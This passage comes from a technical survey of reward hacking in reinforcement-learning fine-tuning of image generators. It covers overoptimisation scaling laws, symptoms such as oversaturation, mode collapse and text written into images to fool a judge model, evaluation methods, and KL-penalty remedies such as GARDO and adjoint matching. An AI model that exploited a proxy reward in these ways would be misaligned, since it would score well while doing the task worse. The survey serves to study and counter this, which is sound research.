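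These images are adversarial examples because they fool the classifier, but the change is plainly visible. A plausible reason is that the generator must produce images from many different starting noises and through a fixed decoder, which may make a precise pattern of invisible changes harder to learn than a shortcut such as fur. The experiment shows that reward backpropagation can find and exploit a frozen network's shortcuts, although ResNet-50 was not trained on human preferences and may have different shortcuts from PickScore or HPSv2.

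Large reward models still have exploitable weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes successful attacks on three leading reward models for language, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The attacks exposed a different weakness in each model.

### True reward against distance from the start

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of texts, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those pairs, and then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

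They measured distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, the gain in gold score was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rise and β the later fall. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, then falls to zero at d = 4. In general, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The model would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking only beyond that point.

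Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it successfully at n = 60,000. They attribute most of the fall to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution, and link α to how much selection is wasted on error. Several of their other findings matter for choosing a reward model:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher.
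- More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were little better than chance.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

They also used the second formula to estimate the benefit of not freezing the reward model. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score should be higher by β·d·log k. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

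A curve of this kind can appear even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits language models trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that, depending on the proxy's errors, true reward can rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

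### How far the preference data can take the generator

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) derives one. It treats optimisation as choosing from a large pool of possible outputs whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ.

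M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. The best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the data limit the possible gain. Separately, a KL divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), however good the reward model is. Putting the two limits together gives

gain ≤ σ√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

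where p is the fraction of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit. They conclude that the KL divergence should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller divergence leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Extra data help only slowly because of the logarithm. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises its square root by about 40%.

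They tested the formula on language models over this range. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But for the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0% against 99.2%. The experiments are good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that it follows the square root of log M.

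The theory also gives an upper limit on true reward but doesn't explain why true reward later falls. The experiments used only outputs from the original language model, so they leave out the shift to new kinds of output that fine-tuning causes.

If the same rule held for images, going from Pick-a-Pic's 584,000 comparisons to the 5 million votes behind the Arena reward model would raise the ceiling by only about 8%. Arena's votes also cover many newer generators, which may well matter more than the number of votes. Even with this much data, Ban and colleagues observed reward hacking and added a separate penalty to their training to counter it.

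### Curves for image generators

Similar curves exist for image generators, but they are less precise. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) comes closest to Gao and colleagues' experiment, plotting proxy scores and separate "gold" scores as flow models train. With existing methods such as Flow-GRPO, the proxy scores rose rapidly while the gold scores fell sharply. When the task was to write text correctly inside a picture, the text took up more and more of the image until little else was left.

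*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The proxy reward and the held-out PickScore rose together early in training, but PickScore later stopped rising or fell. In Pref-GRPO's test with HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 score kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tracked eight measures while training Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the image matched the prompt. PickScore did not rise consistently, although it shares HPSv2's backbone. The scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

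These studies support the general pattern, but they mostly track training steps instead of distance from the original generator (KL divergence), and they assess quality with other networks or by looking at examples. They therefore can't show whether Gao's formulas hold for images or where the turning point lies. That would require human ratings of images from many points in a training run, with the KL divergence measured at each.

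Some evidence suggests that better reward models delay overoptimisation for images too. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that overoptimisation occurs particularly with reward models that agree poorly with human judgements. *RewardDance* (2025) trained image and video generators with ReFL against reward models of different sizes and concluded that larger ones resist hacking better. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for text, but it rests partly on reward curves from training, and the proxy reward also rises when a generator is hacking the reward model. *RewardDance* also suggests that larger generators need larger reward models, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

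## What reward hacking looks like in images, and how it is measured

Hacked images look different depending on the reward, because each reward model overvalues different features. Some symptoms, such as lurid colour, are obvious in a single image, while others, such as a loss of variety, only show up when someone compares many images.

### Symptoms by reward

Clark and colleagues trained generators on the same 45 animal prompts with three different rewards, and the resulting styles clearly differed. One of the rewards, HPSv2, made the images "more colorful but less photorealistic". Hong and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2. Backgrounds became vivid, colours became oversaturated and objects became less accurate.

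Training on PickScore tends to add surplus texture, as Wang and Yu report of their own images from FLUX.1-dev. Their images trained on HPSv2 gained fine detail and stronger light and shadow. By the Bradley-Terry formula, their PickScore gain of about 2.2 points means that people should choose the tuned image about 90% of the time, but Wang and Yu caution that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better image.

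Generators trained on the LAION aesthetic score shift from photographs to drawings. Black and colleagues' generator produced naturalistic animals before training and artistic illustrations afterward. This is expected, because the highest ratings in the predictor's training data had gone mostly to artwork. Late in Clark and colleagues' runs on the same score, the animals became nearly identical, probably because the predictor ignores the prompt, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a horse looks different from a dog.

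Newer reward models also have biases. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example from a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps. The prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, but the generator added a person, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. The paper reports that standard reward models often overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people.

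Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a FLUX.2-dev generator they had trained on a preference reward and two prompt-following rewards. Two recurring faults were unrequested, garbled writing, for example on a napkin, and a drift towards photorealism. A prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph, although the original generator had got the style right.

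The LAION predictor does the opposite, so neither drawings nor photographs reliably indicate reward hacking. A drawing is a reasonable response to the prompt "cat" but not to "a photo of a cat". Even with the prompt, it is hard to tell whether a single image is too realistic. Ban and colleagues therefore look for this drift by comparing each image with the original generator's image for the same prompt.

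### Writing the answer into the picture

In the counting experiment mentioned earlier, Black and colleagues' generator drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them. The misspelled text was close enough for LLaVA to interpret it as the number in the prompt. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, meaning that writing in an image misleads a network about what the image shows.

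Anyone who counts the turtles can see that the picture is wrong, but a measurement based on LLaVA would record a success. The trick worked because LLaVA can read. Many reward models of 2025 and 2026 also use vision-language models, so they may be open to similar tricks, though these newer models are much stronger than LLaVA was in 2023.

In the experiment with the dolphin on a bike, where LLaVA was also the judge, nearly all the images became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes may be more common as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would mean that the generator was exploiting LLaVA.

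In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded FLUX.1-dev for legible text, using a text-recognition program to check whether it wrote the requested words. As in *GRPO-Guard*, Flow-GRPO training led to oversized text, and the rest of the picture looked unnatural. The program can also underrate correct text. It gave only 0.50 out of 1 to an image whose words were correct but slanted.

### Checking with a second reward model

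The easiest test is to score the images with a held-out reward model, one not used in training. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, something has probably gone wrong. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore to measure overoptimisation approximately. Many later papers, including *GARDO*, also report held-out scores.

Hong and colleagues made the most systematic use of this test. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

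- HPSv2.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked eight scores throughout: those from these three reward models, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA (which measures image quality), VQAScore (which measures prompt match through question answering), and UnifiedReward.

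Each generator improved mainly on measures similar to its own reward. Training on the detector or on ORM raised those scores but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, and the generators drew simple scenes centred on single objects. Training on HPSv2 had the reverse effect. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated and unrealistic. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro behaved similarly.

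Because Janus-Pro generates images token by token instead of by diffusion, the details of these curves may not hold for diffusion models. The method itself is also ambiguous, because a falling score might mean that the generator is hacking its reward, or only that the two reward models reward different qualities. If a generator learns to make plain, accurate photographs, the LAION score may well fall without any reward hacking.

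A rising held-out score is also ambiguous because of the shared backbones described earlier. In the SRPO study, ReFL's PickScore rose while its images became less realistic.

Reporting only one part of a held-out score can also hide the damage from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward, which scores prompt alignment, coherence and style separately, to evaluate a generator they described as "severely hacked" after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval's checks. Alignment had risen from 3.30 to 3.45, while coherence had fallen from 3.62 to 3.51 and style from 3.24 to 3.09. The rise in alignment is probably real, since GenEval rewards drawing the requested objects.

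Averages across prompts can also hide overoptimisation on particular ones. In Black and colleagues' ImageReward run, the wolf prompt was the only one of four with significant overoptimisation.

### Broken objects that reward models miss

Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues' generators also produced physical errors, including misshapen tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers suspected that the reward models were not penalising such artifacts.

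To test this, they collected 202 pairs of generated images and had people label them. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. They counted how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, with a tie counting as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
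| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on the 202 pairs would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so HPSv2 and DeQA are no better than guessing here. The aesthetic score and MANIQA are slightly worse than guessing, so training on them may encourage broken objects. UnifiedReward is better than its 65% suggests, because it scored the clean image higher in 78% of the pairs where its two scores differed. But it gave both images the same score in nearly half the pairs, and ties provide no training signal for favoring the clean image.

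Some of the errors are large. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299. With HPSv2's scaling factor of about 100, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into a predicted 87% chance that a person would choose the flawed image.

This test is more relevant to diffusion models than the training curves are, because it examines the reward models directly and doesn't depend on how Janus-Pro learns. However, the test is small, its artifacts may not be typical of those that diffusion models produce, and Hong and colleagues did not include PickScore or HPSv3.

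The last row of the table is Hong and colleagues' remedy. ArtifactReward is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, that answers the question of whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers, the score is

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

They left the model's weights alone and improved the question, using about 200 example images. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure then repeated four steps:

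1. Find the example images that the current question gets wrong.
2. Have a language model reflect on why.
3. Have it write new versions of the question.
4. Keep the versions that make the correct answers most probable.

One of the resulting questions covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, with an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 200 example images overlap with the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlap, the 80% is too high.

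They then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards, trained Janus-Pro again and evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

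| Generator and training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B, untuned | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro 1B, HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro 1B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, untuned | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

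For both sizes, adding ArtifactReward made the images more realistic but somewhat less attractive. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colour.

Without ArtifactReward, HPSv2 training improved the small generator on all three WISE measures, so by this benchmark it did not hack its reward. The large generator's images became prettier but lost realism and a little consistency. This fits DanceGRPO's results with HPSv2.1, which helped the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 on GenEval and hurt the much stronger FLUX. But on EvalAlign, another automatic benchmark, HPSv2 training slightly lowered faithfulness for both the small generator (from 0.764 to 0.757) and the large one (from 0.869 to 0.854).

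No people compared the finished generators, so the gains in realism were measured only by automatic judges. ArtifactReward is itself a frozen proxy. It scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for long enough could learn to produce more of the flawed images that it scores highly.

### Measuring variety

Scores for single images can't detect mode collapse, because a hundred copies of one excellent picture all score highly. The usual measure of variety starts by generating several images for the same prompt. An encoder E turns each image into a vector, and the measure is the average distance between pairs. With squared distances, as in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), and a group of G images, it is

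D = (2 / (G(G − 1))) · Σ ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖²

where the sum runs over all pairs of images. If the images are identical, D is zero.

The choice of encoder matters. One option is the compressor that latent diffusion models already use, but its output closely follows the layout of the pixels, so moving the same dog to the left can look like a big change. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* instead uses DreamSim, which combines features from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO (a network that learned image features without captions) and was fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. PickScore and HPSv2 come from the OpenCLIP family, so DreamSim isn't fully independent of the reward models. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) reports distances from DINO, DreamSim and LPIPS, which makes the result less dependent on one encoder.

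The average distance between images can also fail to show how a generator's outputs have collapsed. Suppose a generator makes four images for a prompt, two copies each of two pictures that are a distance of 1 apart. Of the six pairs, four have distance 1 and two have distance 0, so the average is 0.67. Four different images, all 0.67 apart, have the same average.

More fundamentally, distance doesn't distinguish useful variety from errors. A generator that ignores the prompt half the time, or adds random noise, may score higher than a good one. *It's Never Too Late* therefore reports a CLIP score alongside its distances to measure how well images match their prompts.

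Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by adding a reward for dissimilarity between images in the same batch, measured with LPIPS. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they compared each image with one from the other end of the batch. With a large weight on this term, the images became more varied, but the aesthetic score fell and the images became overly stylised. They also tried randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the generator still collapsed even when they switched off 95% of it.

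Variety across prompts needs its own measurement. D would detect the collapse in Flow-GRPO's PickScore runs, which happened within single prompts. But a generator that gives every portrait the same face could still vary the pose and background, and D might stay fairly high. (DivGenBench, a benchmark for variety, comes up among the remedies.)

### Distance from real images

An older approach compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. The best-known measure of this kind is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It turns every image into a vector, summarises each set by its mean and its spread, and measures how far apart the two summaries are. With only one feature, means μ₁ and μ₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula is

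FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

FID combines errors in the mean and errors in variety into one number. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generator with a mean of 0.5 and the right standard deviation gets an FID of 0.25. A generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets the same score. Training could therefore move a generator from the first state to the second, halving its variety, and the FID would be the same before and after.

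*Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on microscope images for 1,000 epochs and evaluated every five. Late in training, the images lost variety, but an FID based on DINO features stayed flat and noisy. The study left this FID out of its method for choosing the best checkpoint because the score combines quality and diversity. The training used no reward model, so the result is evidence about the measure rather than about reward hacking.

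Reward fine-tuning aims to make images that people like better than the average picture in the original training data, so even a successful generator should move away from real images. A rising FID therefore doesn't show whether the change was good. FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison, so a generator that correctly draws cartoons on request will score badly against a set of photographs.

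### Blind human comparison

The most direct test is to show people images from two or more generators, without saying which generator made which image, and ask them to choose. Wang and colleagues did this for *GDRO*, their method for training a generator on groups of scored images that it made in advance. People compared four generators, and the table shows how often they chose each one as the best. Wang and colleagues left the untuned generator out of the ties.

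| Generator | Text-recognition score | Best text accuracy | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | – | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained further | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Further training with Flow-GRPO raised the automatic score from 0.87 to 0.95, but people hardly noticed a difference in the text. They did notice that the rest of the image got worse, and chose the untuned generator for quality four times as often. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO generator both scored 0.87, yet people chose GDRO's images for quality almost twice as often. Two generators with equal proxy rewards can therefore differ greatly in true reward. The reward came from a text-recognition program, so the size of the effect may differ for human-preference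 models.

Ban and colleagues used a much larger pool of voters, the users of Arena. Their trained FLUX.2-dev gained 69 leaderboard points, from 1133 to 1202. On the usual Elo scale, it should therefore beat the original in about 60% of direct comparisons. Their trained Ideogram 4, which was stronger to begin with, gained about 20 points, for an expected win rate of 53%. The margin of error on each trained generator's score was 13 points, so small improvements are hard to measure even on a public leaderboard.

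Human votes are also too slow to collect at every stage of training. Ban and colleagues therefore compared most of their generators using two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. These are the win rates against the untuned FLUX.2-dev:

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore only | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| DiffusionNFT's mix of rewards | 29.0% | 39.6% |

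Whether the Arena model or PickScore is the better reward depends on the judge. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini on the same 1,000 prompts to pick the best of five checkpoints from each run, so Gemini's figures are probably a little too high.

Both judges rated FLUX.2-dev worse after training with DiffusionNFT's recipe, which uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP as rewards and adds GenEval and text recognition in some stages. In DiffusionNFT's own tests on a weaker generator, scores from three held-out reward models had risen. Training Ideogram 4 on the Arena reward model and a text-recognition reward gave win rates of only 27% and 29%. This fits Ban and colleagues' observation that the reward kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell.

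Human raters can miss reward hacking too. Someone who sees one image per generator for each prompt can't tell that a generator always draws the same face. Voters may also prefer the bright colours and sharp detail that reward models learned to favour from earlier votes, especially if they decide quickly. A study can address the first problem by showing several images from each generator at once, and the second by asking separate questions about realism, prompt match and overall preference, as the SRPO and *GDRO* studies partly did.

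## Penalising departure from the original generator

The KL penalty is meant to keep the generator close to the reference model, whose images the reward model can usually judge more reliably. Most newer remedies of this kind keep the penalty but change where it applies or what it measures distance from.

### The best generator under a KL penalty

For one prompt, write p(x) for the probability that the trained generator makes image x, and p_ref(x) for the same probability under the reference model. Training maximises

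E[ r(x) ] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Now define a new distribution, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β·log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained generator. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if p equals p*. The best possible generator is therefore p*. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the same proof for β = 1.

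Suppose the reference model makes only two images, A and B, each half the time. A scores 1.0, B scores 0.8, and β is 0.1.

| Share of image A | Average score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unchanged) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 88% (the optimum) | 0.976 | 0.033 | 0.943 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.931 |

Without the penalty, the generator should make only A. With it, the best choice is to make A 88% of the time, or about 7 times as often as B. The general rule for the odds comes from dividing p*(A) by p*(B):

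p*(A) / p*(B) = ( p_ref(A) / p_ref(B) ) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

When β is 0.1, the gap of 0.2 gives an exponent of 2, so the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the exponent to 20 and the odds to about 485 million to 1.

A β that works for one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another, because reward models score on different scales. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose an image that is 0.2 points ahead on PickScore only 55% of the time, but they would almost always choose one that is 0.2 ahead on raw HPSv2.

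A weak penalty also doesn't keep the optimum p* close to the original generator. If the scores of the original generator's images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then p* raises the average score by s²/β, at a divergence of s²/(2β²). With s = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the average rises by one standard deviation. With β = 0.01, it rises by ten, and the original generator almost never makes images that score that high. Most training runs stop well before they reach the optimum, so their results depend on when they stop as well as on β.

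### Why the optimum can itself be a collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that mode collapse is often the correct solution to the penalised objective, rather than a training failure that a better algorithm might fix. At odds of 485 million to 1 in favour of image A, even an algorithm that finds the optimum exactly will give users A almost every time, although B scores only slightly lower.

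The second part of their argument is that when two images have equal scores, the exponential is 1, so the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model whatever the value of β. Suppose an object check gives every correct picture a score of 1. If the original generator draws correct pictures in a photographic style ten times as often as in a watercolour style, the optimal generator does too. Lowering β removes more of the incorrect pictures but leaves that ratio unchanged.

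*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every outcome that the reference model could produce, and draws the apparently opposite conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is right, but a non-zero probability can be tiny, such as one in 485 million. For anyone who generates a few dozen images, the guarantee only matters if β is fairly large compared with the differences in score.

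*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, outcomes would then appear in proportion to their rewards, so A and B would appear in a ratio of 5 to 4.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward less. According to their 2026 summary, they raise the reward of good outcomes that are rare under the reference model by just enough to make all good outcomes equally likely. If two images score 1.0 but one is ten times rarer, then at β = 0.1 the rare one gets an extra 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. This improved diversity without lowering quality in language models and a model that designs molecules. They did not test it on images, where it would be harder to apply because a diffusion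 model doesn't readily give the probability of a finished image.

### Adding up the penalty over the denoising steps

That missing probability is also a problem for the KL penalty, because the divergence between two generators' finished images depends on how likely each image is. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a policy gradient method from the same month as DDPO, instead penalises the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. The paper proves that the divergence between the finished images is at most this sum.

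Each step is easy to handle. Given the current noisy image, both generators draw the next one from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation s and different means, so the divergence is

‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / 2s²

If s is 0.1 and the two networks output 0.52 and 0.50 for one pixel, that pixel adds 0.02² / (2 × 0.1²), or 0.02. The same difference at each of 50 steps would add 1.0. Because the sum is an upper limit, it can overstate the change. A generator that reaches exactly the same images by different paths is still penalised.

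Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the run with the penalty reached both a high ImageReward score and a high aesthetic score, while the run without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. This comparison used only one prompt, with 50 images per generator. Training with the penalty on 183 prompts raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58 and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged, at 5.35 against 5.31.

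The penalty didn't stop training from correcting a mistake in the generator. Stable Diffusion often generated pictures related to a whiskey brand when given the prompt "Four roses", which is also the brand's name. After training on this prompt, it produced flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Flow-GRPO penalises flow models in the same way. With the noisy sampler described earlier, the divergence for one step is

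(Δt/2) · ( 1/g + g(1 − t)/2t )² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

so the penalty is a weighted squared difference between two velocity predictions. The weights matter. If g is 0.7 throughout, the same difference in velocity costs about ten times as much at t = 0.1, near the finished image, as at t = 0.9, where the layout forms. Several later methods drop the weights and penalise the plain squared difference.

The penalty adds computation because the reference model has to make its own prediction at every penalised step. Clark and colleagues compared a KL penalty with shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which avoids the extra computation.

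### The starting noise and adjoint matching

In the formula for flow models, the penalty also grows without limit as g approaches zero. With a deterministic sampler, any change makes the penalty infinite. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, trace this to a more general fault in the step-by-step penalty, which is that training can't change the starting noise.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, one starting noise always leads to image A and another always leads to B. The two noises are equally common, and training doesn't change that. To make A more often, the generator would have to turn B's noise into A, which the reference model never does. The penalised optimum therefore leaves the generator unchanged, with odds of 1 to 1 instead of the 7 to 1 under p*. If the sampler adds some noise, the optimum falls between these two odds. Language models have no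 starting noise, so they don't have this problem.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve this by adding much more noise during fine-tuning, enough to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Their "memoryless" schedule for a standard flow model is g² = 2t/(1 − t), which gives g = 1.4 at t = 0.5 and g = 4.2 at t = 0.9. They prove that the optimum is then exactly p*, including for flow models that normally sample without noise.

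They also introduce a training algorithm, which gives the paper its name. It needs the gradient of the reward model but avoids differentiating through a chain of changing networks:

1. Generate an image with the memoryless noise and keep the whole path.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the finished image.
3. Carry this gradient back along the path through the original generator's steps, which gives a target for each step.
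4. Train the network, with an ordinary squared error, to depart from the original generator at each step by the amount that the target specifies.

The targets are not the true gradient, because step 3 leaves out the effect of the changes made so far. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that this shortcut keeps the same optimum and avoids the terms that take the most computation. The paper also extends the method to other noise schedules, since the memoryless schedule is sufficient for reaching p* but may not be necessary.

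Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that their method scores better on held-out reward models than earlier methods, with good diversity. But their proof covers only how accurately training reaches p*. If the reward model overrates oversaturated images, p* contains too many of them, and a more accurate algorithm will reproduce that excess more closely.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

The rule for the odds shows when the penalty is useful. If the reference model makes two images equally often and the reward model scores the worse one higher, training will favour the worse image, and a larger β limits the damage. If the reward model ranks the two correctly, the same β only slows useful learning. GARDO, by He and colleagues, builds on this observation with three changes to Flow-GRPO.

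**Selective penalties.** GARDO penalises only images whose training reward looks suspiciously high compared with their scores from two other reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each of the three models, it calculates the share of the other images in the batch that an image outscores. The suspicion score is the share for the training reward minus the average of the other two shares. For example, an image that outscores 95% of the batch on text rendering but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward gets 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70. At first, GARDO penalises the most suspicious 10% of images. This proportion rises or falls by a tenth when the average suspicion score moves outside its range over the last 20 rounds, though it stayed near 10% in practice. The two extra models are used only to select images, and training doesn't try to raise their scores.

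**A moving reference model.** GARDO replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, and at least every 100 updates. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero. This keeps the penalty from dominating as the generator improves, but the penalty then limits only how fast the generator moves away from the original, not how far.

The third change favours variety. GARDO measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour among the images for the same prompt, using features from DINOv3, an image encoder. It multiplies the image's advantage by this distance only if the advantage is positive, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. If two images both have an advantage of 1.0 and their nearest neighbours are 0.3 and 0.1 away, their new advantages are 0.3 and 0.1, and the more unusual image counts three times as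 much.

He and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that magnifies tiny differences in score. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 updates on text rendering and, in a separate run, 2,000 on GenEval's object check. The diversity figure is the rescaled average distance between DINOv3 features.

| Training | Text score | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
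|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Uniform penalty, no division | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

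Removing the division had almost no downside, but it recovered only about 0.2 of the 1.6 HPSv3 points lost to text training. The division is therefore at most a small part of the problem here.

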